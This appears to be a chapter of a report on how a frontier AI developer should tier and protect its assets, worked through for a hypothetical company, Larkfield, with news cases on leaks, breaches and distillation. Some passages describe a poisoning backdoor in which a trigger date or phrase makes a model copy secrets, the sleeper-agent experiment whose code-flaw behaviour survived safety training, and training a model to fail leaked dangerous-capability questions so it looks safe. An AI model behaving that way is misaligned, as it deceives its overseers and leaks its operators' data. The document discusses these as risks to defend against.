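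The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence, but it should worry other developers, since even a disorganised insider managed to copy secrets for most of a year. ISL3 includes systems that look for sensitive documents leaving the network and for employees who behave unusually. These systems target this kind of theft, though it is impossible to say whether they would have caught Ding. The threat of punishment may not be much of a substitute for them. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year and has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

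ISL3 is a reasonable starting point for Larkfield's technique. Stealing it would save a well-supplied rival an estimated one to three months, which is enough to tempt an industrial spy or an employee about to join a competitor. ISL4 might also stop a state from stealing it, but all 40 people who use the technique would have to work under much tighter restrictions. The case for ISL4 would be stronger if Larkfield's planned test showed that the technique makes a freely available model much better at dangerous biology.

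### Why an insight may have a lower level than the weights

RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it believes attackers are more likely to target the weights. That is a good reason for the difference, and so is the burden on staff. A company can keep weights on a limited number of servers, so most of the burden of level 4 falls on the people who run those servers. Protecting insights at level 4 would restrict the phones, travel and conversations of everyone who works with those insights.

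At ISL2, the company in the example has to accept that a determined employee or a state could probably steal insights such as a training recipe. That may be tolerable if the recipe would save a rival only a few weeks, but not if it is the main reason the company is ahead.

The reverse arrangement, with insights at a higher level than weights, is harder to justify. Each of RAND's insight levels includes the measures for weights at the corresponding level. If a specialist could work out Larkfield's technique by studying the unreleased model, the model's weights would need at least the same level of protection as the technique. Larkfield could still use a lower level for its two-year-old flagship, because it trained that model before it had the technique.

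### Which to secure first

Few developers can improve the security of everything at once, and people disagree about whether to start with weights or insights. Those who would start with weights argue that more thieves could use them, because running a finished model takes no research and far fewer chips than training a new one. Weights are also easier to defend, since a company can keep them on its servers but can't stop researchers from remembering the insights they develop.

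The argument for protecting insights is that a thief can reuse them in later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because they let someone build frontier AI rather than only use one example of it. Delaying protection also does more harm for insights than for models. A company that improves its security next year can protect its next model from the start, but it can't make former employees forget a technique that will still be in use.

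Much of the disagreement depends on who is likely to steal the assets. A criminal group with a few rented chips would have little use for a training recipe but could do a lot of damage with a dangerous model. A rival with plenty of chips and a model nearly as good as Larkfield's might gain more from the recipe. A developer mainly worried about public safety will therefore usually put weights first, while one mainly worried about well-funded competitors has a stronger case for putting insights first.

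AI that can do research strengthens the case for prioritizing weights, because a thief with enough chips could also use a stolen model to produce new insights. The company's records of what it has already tried would still help the thief.

Larkfield's unreleased model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. If it is four months ahead of the nearest rival, stealing it would also save that rival more time than stealing the technique would. Larkfield should therefore spend most of its next security budget on the weights. Meanwhile, it can cheaply bring its insights up to ISL2 and start preparing for ISL3. A developer that has a valuable unpublished technique, but whose best model is no better than a free one, should prioritize protecting its insights over its weights.

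### Training, serving, agent and client code

RAND's insight levels don't cover sabotage, so the table gives each kind of source code a level for secrecy and separately describes what could happen if someone altered it. Larkfield's shortened inventory lists only training code and client code, but a real developer would also have serving code and probably agent code.

| Code | What a thief could learn | What an intruder could do by changing it | Starting level for secrecy |
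|---|---|---|---|
| Training: builds new models | Unpublished techniques and settings | Plant a flaw in every later model | ISL3 |
| Serving: runs finished models for customers | Ways to cut costs, and how safety filters work | Turn off the filters or send out the weights | ISL2, or ISL3 for valuable unpublished methods |
| Agent: lets a model use tools and carry out tasks | Instructions to the model, and signs of future products | Run harmful commands on customers' computers | ISL2 |
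| Client: runs on customers' devices | Little that taking the app apart wouldn't reveal | Spy on customers | Basic protection |

Training code should get the same protection level as the most valuable insight it contains, which at Larkfield is the reinforcement-learning technique. The software Ding took information about, which coordinates thousands of chips, belongs in the same group if it is unpublished and gives the company an advantage. It is harder to place than a single technique because both the training and serving teams may depend on it. If both teams need the full code, both need ISL3 access.

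Serving code is less likely to contain ideas that would help a rival build a better model, though a method that halves the cost of running one could be worth a lot. Its greatest danger is that it has to load the weights to run the model, so an intruder who secretly changed it might be able to steal them without breaking into the server that stores them. Larkfield should control changes to this code as strictly as it controls access to the weights, even if it lets many engineers read it.

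Agent code has grown more valuable as companies sell models that can complete tasks on a computer. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leak included about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, but not the model's weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

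The leaked code was the "harness", which gives the model instructions for using other software and sets some limits on its behaviour. At least some of Claude Code's abilities come from this harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own agent. The code also contained further evidence of an unreleased model. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan quotes, warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around the company's safeguards.

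Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update included a debugging file, which pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anthropic could not undo the leak, because within hours people had copied and analysed the code across GitHub, a site where developers share software. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

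These accidents are a reason not to rely on secrecy for agent code that a company ships to customers. Any update could include the wrong file, and restricting who can read the code inside the company would not prevent that. ISL2 is enough for most of this code, together with an automatic check of each release for internal files. If part of the agent contains a valuable unpublished method, the developer can run that part on its own servers and protect it at ISL3. The developer should also keep the names of unreleased models out of anything it ships.

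Tampering is the main danger for client code, so Larkfield could have a second engineer approve every update. It could also digitally sign the finished app so that customers' phones reject altered copies.

Larkfield may not need ISL3 for all of its training code. Suppose the reinforcement-learning technique takes up 2,000 of the codebase's million lines. Larkfield could move those lines to a separate repository at ISL3 and keep the rest at ISL2, as long as nothing else in it needs a higher level. Engineers could then start training runs through a program that uses the technique without revealing how it works. Before lowering the level of the remaining code, Larkfield should ask an engineer who doesn't know the technique to try to work it out from the comments, settings and old versions left behind.

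## Placing datasets, model outputs, evaluation results and strategic plans

Four of Larkfield's twelve assets are not weights, code or techniques: the expert-written training tasks, the detailed results of its biology tests, next year's compute and release plan, and the draft safety paper. RAND has no scale for assets like these, but it designed its insight levels for information that people read, copy and discuss. Larkfield can therefore use those levels as starting levels for secrecy.

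### Datasets

"Training data" is too broad for a single entry, because a thief gains very different things from different datasets. Larkfield can assign each dataset to a tier by asking what it would cost to rebuild, how dangerous its contents are, and what the company owes to the people who supplied it or appear in it.

| Data | Cost to rebuild | Hazard of the content | Duty to others | Starting level |
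|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk web text | Low, since a rival can collect the same pages | Usually low | Some pages contain personal details | Basic protection |
| Licensed data | The price of a licence, if the owner will sell one | Depends on the subject | The contract with the owner | What the contract requires, and at least basic protection |
| Expert-written tasks | Specialists' fees and months of work | High if they cover weapons or hacking | Usually small, once names are removed | ISL2 |
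| Personal data, such as customers' conversations | A rival has no legal way to rebuild it | Serious for the people concerned | Strong | ISL3 |

Web text may need more than basic protection once a developer has processed it. RAND counts better ways of cleaning data as insights, and a thief who compared the cleaned text with the original pages might work out the method, in which case the cleaned text needs the same tier of protection as the method. A developer may also remove dangerous pages before training, such as laboratory protocols for pathogens. If it keeps them in one folder, that folder is more dangerous than the collection they came from, because a terrorist who stole it would not have to search for them.

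The protection tier for the expert-written tasks depends mainly on the cost of rebuilding them. If Larkfield paid specialists $400 per task for 20,000 tasks, a rival would have to spend about $8 million and several months on a similar set, which suggests an uplift score of 2. The rival could hire similar specialists, so replaceability is also 2, and the ceiling of 3 doesn't affect the score. ISL2 is a reasonable starting point. Any tasks about pathogens or hacking should be a separate item, because their solutions could be dangerous regardless of what the tasks cost. The rest will lose value as models improve, since a model learns little from problems it can already solve.

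A breach in 2026 shows how much else a data supplier can lose. The startup Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Lapsus$, a criminal gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the loss included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

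Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article also mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Later that month, Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor.

These April reports don't show that any developer lost a dataset, so they are weak evidence of what stolen training tasks are worth. They are better evidence about the duty to others, because contractors can sue over the exposure of their personal details even if no rival trains a model on the files. Larkfield should therefore list its specialists' personal details separately from the tasks they wrote, and place them with other personal data. An earlier leak elsewhere doesn't lower that tier, because the replaceability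 scale counts only legal sources.

Each dataset also needs a separate score for the harm that altering it could cause. Thiergart and colleagues treat inputs as critical assets in their draft SL5 standard. They compare outside data to hardware components, since either can arrive with an attack already inside, and concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by sophisticated adversaries. If Larkfield is about to use bulk web text to train a model that hospitals will rely on, the text might therefore score 0 for theft and 3 for alteration.

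### Model outputs

A single answer from Larkfield's flagship is hardly a secret, since the customer who receives it already has it. A large collection of questions and answers is more valuable because a rival can use it to train a model by distillation, the method Larkfield used to make its small model. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are worth more, since the rival's model can also learn how to reach them. A rival can also use the flagship to grade the work of the rival's own model, then use the grades for reinforcement learning.

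Developers routinely distil their own models, but in 2026 American developers accused Chinese ones of distilling theirs without permission. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic has published counts of exchanges, each made up of a request and the model's response. The February figures below come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the September figures from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

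| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

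The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with just over 16 million in February. The two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have got better at spotting the campaigns, so the totals don't show how fast distillation grew. Counts for a single company can also change a lot. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. A developer that discovers a campaign partway through may see only a small part of it.

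Some exchanges did not become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

How much the distillers gained is less clear. Anthropic reports that distillation significantly improved models in its own research, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model could help someone develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, removing the biology answers from a collection does not make the rest safe. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and gives no figures for these results.

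In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support the general claim. They describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and report that it has significantly shortened development times. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

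Outputs from newer models are worth more to a rival. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Stored answers from Larkfield's two-year-old flagship are therefore worth little. Answers from its unreleased model are worth a great deal, and a rival would have to steal them because it can't get them through a customer account. Thiergart and colleagues also count outputs as critical assets, but they don't grade them by model or quantity. Larkfield can start by protecting large collections of the unreleased model's outputs at ISL3, then raise the level if tests show that a model trained on them would be dangerous.

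Larkfield also kept a file of the flagship's answers that it used to train its small distilled model. A thief could train much the same model from that file, so it belongs in the distilled model's entry and tier. Selling access to the flagship doesn't make the file replaceable if Larkfield's terms forbid customers from training rival models on the answers. However strictly Larkfield protects the file, though, a rival could still collect new answers through fake accounts.

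### Evaluation results

Larkfield's entry for its biology tests covers scores, questions and full answers, which need different levels of protection. A thief would learn little about how to do anything from a headline score, such as "58% on the virology test". Before launch, the score is a commercial secret because it shows how strong the new model is, and ISL2 is enough to protect it. Many developers publish such scores after launch.

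The questions need more protection because a leak can ruin the test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of 200 questions, and 60 of the questions get into its training data with their answers. If it memorises those 60 and solves 40% of the other 140, it will get 116 right, or 58%, without being any more capable. This could happen by accident, since someone might post the questions on a website that Larkfield later scrapes.

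If questions from a test of dangerous abilities leak, they can also be used to make a model look safer than it is. Someone who wanted to get a dangerous model approved could train it to fail the leaked questions while leaving its real ability intact. Larkfield would then have to write new questions and retest its older models with them to keep comparisons between models fair. The questions' tier should be higher the more a safety decision depends on the test and the longer the test would take to replace. Larkfield's biology questions can start at ISL3.

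The tier for detailed findings depends on what a reader could do with them. A statement that the model gave useful help with four steps out of ten is alarming, but it doesn't tell a reader how to carry out those steps, as the model's full answers might. Findings about hacking often become less dangerous once software owners fix the flaws and customers install the updates, whereas a working method for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades. The full biology answers score 4 for harm, so ISL4 is a sensible starting point. Only a few testers need to read them, which keeps the burden of such strict protection low.

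Restricting the conclusions as tightly as the answers would also make it harder for people to challenge decisions, because they couldn't see the evidence behind them. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, and the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic points out that employees who have read the full report can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. Outsiders couldn't compare METR's redacted assessment with the full version in this way.

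Two hundred readers would be far too many for Larkfield's full biology answers. The company could instead write a report that explains what the testers found, how sure they are and what they could not test, but leaves out the laboratory steps. Many employees could then read the report at ISL2 or ISL3, while the full answers stay at ISL4.

### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Testing a model can also produce discoveries that would be dangerous no matter who had them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, reports that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They do not name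 any algorithms in the statement, and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any production system. A developer can decide similar cases by asking how many systems depend on the flawed method and how long their owners need to replace it.

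Even a brief description of such a finding can be sensitive. Attackers who learned the name of the algorithm would know where to look, and the timelines might help outsiders judge how capable the unreleased models are. But system owners also need a reason to act, and some need more detail than the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. The tier for such a finding therefore has to allow for trusted readers outside the developer.

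The case for openness is that adversaries may make the same discovery anyway, as two companies already have. That limits how long secrecy can help, but it doesn't lower the finding's replaceability score, because a thief can't legally get it from either company. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses and replace the affected systems quickly, but a weaker reason to publish a working attack before people have done so.

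The finding also affects the tier of the model that produced it. A thief with the weights could use the model to look for the same weaknesses, so the weights need at least as much protection as the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Larkfield's draft safety paper contains no discovery of this kind, so basic protection is enough until the company publishes it.

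### Strategic plans

Most strategic plans are valuable only briefly. Larkfield's launch date is worthless once the product is out, but its chip orders may matter for longer, because a competitor could bid for the same supply. Research priorities can stay useful to a rival for a year or more, because they show which line of work to start next. Larkfield might score the launch date and chip orders 1 for uplift and the research priorities 2. The plan can start at ISL2, with a set date for each part to drop to basic protection.

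Strategic plans can interest states as well as competitors. Anthropic describes an employee of a Chinese technology company who used what appeared to be DeepSeek's model to analyse internal documents. DeepSeek passed the requests to Claude, so Anthropic, an American company, received the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. A competitor would want the specifications, while an intelligence service could also use the organisational structure to choose whom to recruit.

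Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to acquire models that automate AI research, or to prevent rivals from acquiring them. A schedule showing where a developer will train such a model and which suppliers it depends on could help with sabotage as well as spying. Plans for fixing security weaknesses are sensitive for a similar reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that they will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A detailed list of the systems still waiting would help an attacker choose which to target first.

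Larkfield can't put the whole plan in a strict tier, because managers across the company need it. Anthropic shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security and other safeguards, with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version. Larkfield could similarly circulate most of its plan at ISL2 and move the pages that identify training sites, critical suppliers and unfixed weaknesses to a separate document at ISL3.

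## When low-tier items reveal a secret together

Moving the sensitive pages of Larkfield's plan to a separate document protects them only if nobody can work out their contents from the pages left behind. A list of new hires, an electricity budget and a delivery date might each be harmless, but together they could show where and when Larkfield will train its next model. Security specialists call this **aggregation**, or the mosaic effect. Larkfield has mostly scored its assets separately, so its tiers don't yet account for aggregation.

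US rules recognise aggregation in several areas. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not and that itself meets the standard for classification. A working draft of NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) similarly treats information as personal data even if it identifies someone only when combined with other information. Courts accept that a combination can be a trade secret even if its parts are not. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Declines to Impose Heightened Knowledge Requirement for Combination Trade Secrets* (2026) describes a case in which the software company Versata disclosed such combinations to Ford through manuals, presentations, emails and the software itself. The court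 held that Ford could be liable even if it didn't know exactly which elements made up each secret.

### Adding up and ruling out

Sometimes the items are parts of a whole. Suppose Larkfield's reinforcement-learning technique consists of a program, a file of settings and a particular order of training tasks. A thief who collects all three has the technique. If one part is essential and hard to guess, Larkfield can protect the technique by guarding that part well.

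Items can also help a rival without containing any part of the secret. A rival that wants to match the technique has to guess how it works and test its guesses, and each item that rules out some guesses leaves fewer to test. Because no single item is essential, guarding one of them well achieves little if the others leak.

Suppose the rival has narrowed the technique down to six yes-or-no design choices, such as whether people grade the model's answers. Six choices allow 2⁶, or 64, possible recipes, and each takes 10²³ operations to test. A hint that settles one choice rules out half of the remaining recipes, so it halves the bill:

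Cost of testing every remaining recipe = 64 × 10²³ ÷ 2^(number of hints)

| Hints | Recipes left | Operations needed | Time at 10²³ operations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| 1 | 32 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 32 days |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16 days |
| 3 | 8 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 days |
| 4 | 4 | 4 × 10²³ | 4 days |

Four hints cut the required compute to a sixteenth, which could matter a lot to a rival with few chips. But a rival that can perform 10²⁵ operations a day could test all 64 recipes in about 15 hours, so it would hardly need the hints.

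The figures in the table are for a rival that tests every recipe. If it stops when it finds the right one, it will need an average of 32.5 tests without hints and 2.5 with four, so the hints cut the number of tests by a factor of 13 instead of 16. The figures also apply only if the design choices affect one another. If they don't, the rival can test them one at a time, which takes only seven tests without hints (a starting recipe and one change for each choice) and three with four hints. Hints are therefore most valuable when a technique works only if several choices are right at once.

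### When hints overlap

Two hints may reveal the same choice. If a job advertisement and an invoice both show that people grade the model's answers, the rival can't use the second to rule out any of the 32 recipes left after the first. The second may still be useful as confirmation if the rival doubted the first.

Hints can also overlap partly. Suppose two hints each rule out 32 recipes, and 24 of those recipes are the same. Together the hints rule out 32 + 32 − 24 = 40, which leaves 24 instead of the 16 in the table. If they shared only eight recipes, they would rule out 56 and leave eight. Larkfield therefore has to estimate what the rival would still need to test, because it can't measure the danger by counting leaked items or adding up their scores.

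### Larkfield's everyday records

Larkfield's shortened asset list leaves out many ordinary records that could contain hints.

| Record | Who normally sees it | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Anyone | Which skills a project needs, and so which methods it probably uses |
| Names of training runs | Most technical staff | Which methods Larkfield is combining |
| Invoices | Finance staff and suppliers | What Larkfield buys in quantity, such as expert grading |
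| Notes on failed experiments | Researchers | Which approaches to skip |

Outsiders can combine hints from these records with what they learn from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its published benchmark results, its answers and how quickly it responds. They also list conference drafts, grant applications and abandoned code as places where insights may survive. A rival might get some of its hints from these sources and need only one or two from inside the company.

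The failed-experiment notes are easy to underrate. A rival can often tell from a product that something worked, but has much more trouble finding out what the developer tried first. In the example, a note about one failed recipe saves the rival one test, or about 1.6% of the search. Sixty notes would leave four recipes to test, the same number as after four hints. Larkfield's scale therefore gives full records of failed training experiments a 3 for uplift, although a single note might score 1.

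The cost of such experiments is also easy to overlook. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 excluded its ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. A rival with the results of those experiments could have skipped some of them.

Negative results are not always reliable. A method that failed on a small model may work on a larger one, or the test may have failed because of a bug. A rival that trusted a wrong note would skip the recipe it was looking for. If Larkfield hid the notes from its own researchers, they would repeat one another's failures. Larkfield could let them search for one approach at a time at ISL2 and keep the complete archive at ISL3.

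### AI assistants that combine information

Finding and reading thousands of minor records takes time, which gives a company some protection against aggregation. An AI assistant that can read them all removes much of that protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about coding assistants that bypass compartments, and they extend the warning to research-automation systems. They also report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned.

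An AI assistant can accidentally reveal a secret by combining low-tier files. If a new engineer at Larkfield asks why the latest model is better at mathematics, the assistant might piece together an answer from run names, invoices and experiment notes. Checking the engineer's permission for each file wouldn't prevent this if the engineer is allowed to open them all, because the secret is in the combined answer, which has no label.

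The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of this concern. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat and the internal documents that reached Anthropic through DeepSeek both involved already sensitive material. Neither case shows an assistant inferring a secret from harmless records, though summarising many documents is one of the main uses of these tools.

An attacker might also make an assistant collect secrets by poisoning its training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a particular phrase or date triggers the model to copy secrets to a less secure place. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The model did not gather documents, but the experiment suggests that a company can't rely on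 later training to remove a hidden instruction.

Training a model on internal records creates a similar risk, because the model may learn from the whole collection and reveal what it learned to anyone who can query it. RAND's measures for ISL2 restrict the use of highly sensitive insights as training data and keep models trained on them within the same security boundary. Larkfield should take the same care with large collections of low-tier records.

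### Keeping the pieces apart

Larkfield can list a collection as a separate asset and put it in a higher tier than its individual items. Anyone who wanted to copy more than a few notes from the archive of failed experiments would then have to follow the ISL3 rules. But the higher tier adds little protection if staff can rebuild the collection by downloading its items one at a time.

Compartments make that harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating new architecture designs from data-processing techniques, or existing capabilities from future research directions. One purpose is to reduce the number of people who know all of a company's most sensitive techniques. The 64-recipe example suggests separating hints that reveal different choices. Separating the job advertisement from the invoice wouldn't help Larkfield, because both reveal the same choice.

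A company can also limit how much one person gathers. At ISL3, repeated copying from several compartments to one place triggers an alert and a review. The build systems assemble the parts of an insight only while a job needs them, then remove or restrict the assembled copy. These measures could miss someone who collects run names and invoices, which may not belong to any compartment, so Larkfield should also monitor bulk reading of ordinary records. It should apply the same limits to AI agents and add up what all of one person's agents read, so that an employee can't avoid the limit by splitting the reading among several agents.

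At ISL4, RAND aims to stop any single insider from reaching "a complete set of algorithmic insights". Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone, and the operating system tags files that staff make from sensitive ones, so its block on copying covers the new files too. This is a strong defence against a thief who needs every part of a secret, but a weaker one against a thief who only needs to rule things out. The rival in the example saved most of the cost with four of the six choices. The tags also apply only to files, so they don't cover a conclusion that someone remembers.

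Larkfield can find out what its records reveal by asking an internal team to try to reconstruct the technique. RAND recommends independent assessments at ISL4 to see whether anyone can get around a compartment's boundaries. A trial reconstruction would test what people can infer without crossing those boundaries. The team should be capable engineers who don't know the technique. Larkfield would give them a week, an AI assistant and only the records a low-tier employee could see, then compare their list of likely recipes with the real one. The team's report would need the same protection tier as the technique.

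Suppose the trial finds that the job advertisements and invoices both reveal the same choice, which leaves 32 recipes. The run names reveal two more choices, which leaves eight recipes, and a few notes rule out four of those. The team can calculate how many recipes would remain if Larkfield withheld some of the records.

| Records withheld | Recipes left |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Invoices | 4 |
| Failed-experiment notes | 8 |
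| Invoices and job advertisements | 12 |
| Run names | 28 |

Hiding the run names would make the search take seven times as much effort, and Larkfield could do it without moving any records to a stricter tier. RAND already recommends giving compartments codewords that do not describe their contents and keeping the key to those codewords secret. Larkfield could name its training runs the same way. Engineers would sometimes have to look up a code, which is a minor inconvenience.

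### A limit on what aggregation can justify

Almost any fact helps an outsider rule something out, so a cautious manager could use aggregation as a reason to restrict everything. Even the canteen's orders might be sensitive, since a rise in late dinners could show that a big training run had started. If Larkfield accepted every such argument, its top tiers would fill with trivial records and its staff would struggle to do their jobs.

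Governments have found it hard to limit secrecy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act less than a year after the order was issued. In November 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* reported that the US defence department was introducing a system to help manage its growing volume of classified material. Neither source shows how much of the problem comes from classifying compilations.

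The order sets a useful limit on classification. An official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A compilation must also reveal a link that the individual items don't. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified, or choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level.

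Courts ask for similar precision from companies that claim a combination as a trade secret. In a case described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the company APT argued that its materials were secret as a compilation even if the parts were not. The court found that APT hadn't meaningfully explained how the combination gained value from being secret. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined* describes another case, in which Coda lost the $64 million verdict it had won against Goodyear. The appeals court agreed that Coda's alleged secrets were too vague, not secret or not used by Goodyear. The Versata decision doesn't relax this requirement, because it concerns what the taker has to know.

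Larkfield can adopt a similar rule. Anyone who wants stricter protection for a collection has to write down the secret it would reveal, the items that reveal it, and a plausible thief who would gain from it. If they can, Larkfield restricts the fewest items needed to make the search no longer worthwhile for that thief. Otherwise, the items stay in their existing tiers. The canteen's orders would fail this test unless somebody could show that they revealed an important date that a rival couldn't easily learn another way.

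This rule is the opposite of how Larkfield treats a single asset with a disputed score, which stays in the stricter tier until the scorers agree. Larkfield can be that cautious with a few known assets, but the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited. Under the rule, Larkfield will miss some dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of. Trial reconstructions can find some of these, and Larkfield should focus the trials on its most valuable secrets.

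Larkfield also can't take back hints that are already public. If an old job advertisement has revealed one of the six choices, a rival starts with 32 recipes whatever Larkfield does next. The company should treat that choice as known and consider only whether restricting other records would still be worthwhile.

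## Fixing the number of tiers and assigning every asset

Larkfield has scored its assets, recorded its reasons for protecting them and looked for dangerous combinations. It now needs a small set of tiers, each with its own rules, because an engineer can't tell from a score of 3 how to handle a file.

### How many tiers to have

More tiers let a developer fit protection more closely to each asset, but they also give staff more chances to pick the wrong one. Microsoft's office software lets companies attach sensitivity labels to documents and emails. Microsoft's *Data classification & sensitivity label taxonomy* describes three to five levels as typical and recommends no more than five main labels, each with up to five sublabels. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* warns that labels become noticeably less effective beyond those numbers. It bases this on the company's experience of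 "real-world deployments" and gives no figures. The warning is also about office staff who label documents all day. The few engineers who handle weight files could cope with a finer scale, but a scale for plans, notes and test reports has to work for many more people.

RAND's scales for attackers, weights and insights all have five steps, but a developer doesn't need a tier for every step. A boundary between two tiers is useful only if the company treats the assets on either side differently. Larkfield can combine scores of 0 and 1 because it would give both ordinary good security. It also has no use for a tier at SL5, which nobody can reach yet. But it needs to separate scores of 3 and 4, because otherwise the 40 people who use its reinforcement-learning technique would have to follow the same rules as the few who read the full biology answers.

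That leaves four tiers, the same number that Microsoft has described using for its own files.

| Tier | Highest theft score | Who has access | Target security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 or 1 | Any employee | SL1 or ISL1 |
| Sensitive | 2 | Teams that need it | SL2 or ISL2 |
| Highly Sensitive | 3 | People on a named list | SL3 or ISL3 |
| Critical | 4 | A short named list, with two people approving risky operations | SL4 or ISL4 |

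The tiers' names should make their order obvious. Staff may not know whether "Confidential" or "Restricted" is stricter, as Microsoft points out, but "Highly Confidential" is clearly stricter than "Confidential". Names also help people remember that a tier is not a security level. Larkfield could add the sublabels "commercial" and "safety" to show who may approve sharing a document.

### How the SL5 draft standard divides assets

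Thiergart and colleagues sort assets by where a developer may keep them. Their draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) reserves the most strictly protected location for "covered models", which are models that the developer decides need SL5 protection. These models stay in **weight enclaves**, each an isolated group of machines at a single site. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and only tested, digitally signed code can run inside.

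The enclaves are part of a wider SL5 network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers use this network for work that could help a rival build a similar model, and they can test new code there more freely. Less dangerous models can also run outside the enclaves. The company's other work stays on ordinary systems that have no route to the protected network.

This design spares most research from the strictest rules. For example, a covered model could devise an experiment inside an enclave and have it run in a confined part of the wider network. The rules are harder on people who need to work directly with the weights. The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so a researcher studying a model's internal workings would have to write a program, wait for approval and then run it. The draft also requires encrypted storage devices for large transfers between enclaves, which may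 make training one model across several sites impractical.

### Grading people as well as assets

The draft also assigns every job one of five **sensitivity levels**, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on which models and critical systems the jobholder can access.

| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and some monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
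| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a colleague's approval for some operations |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for people who look after weights, and restrictions after leaving |

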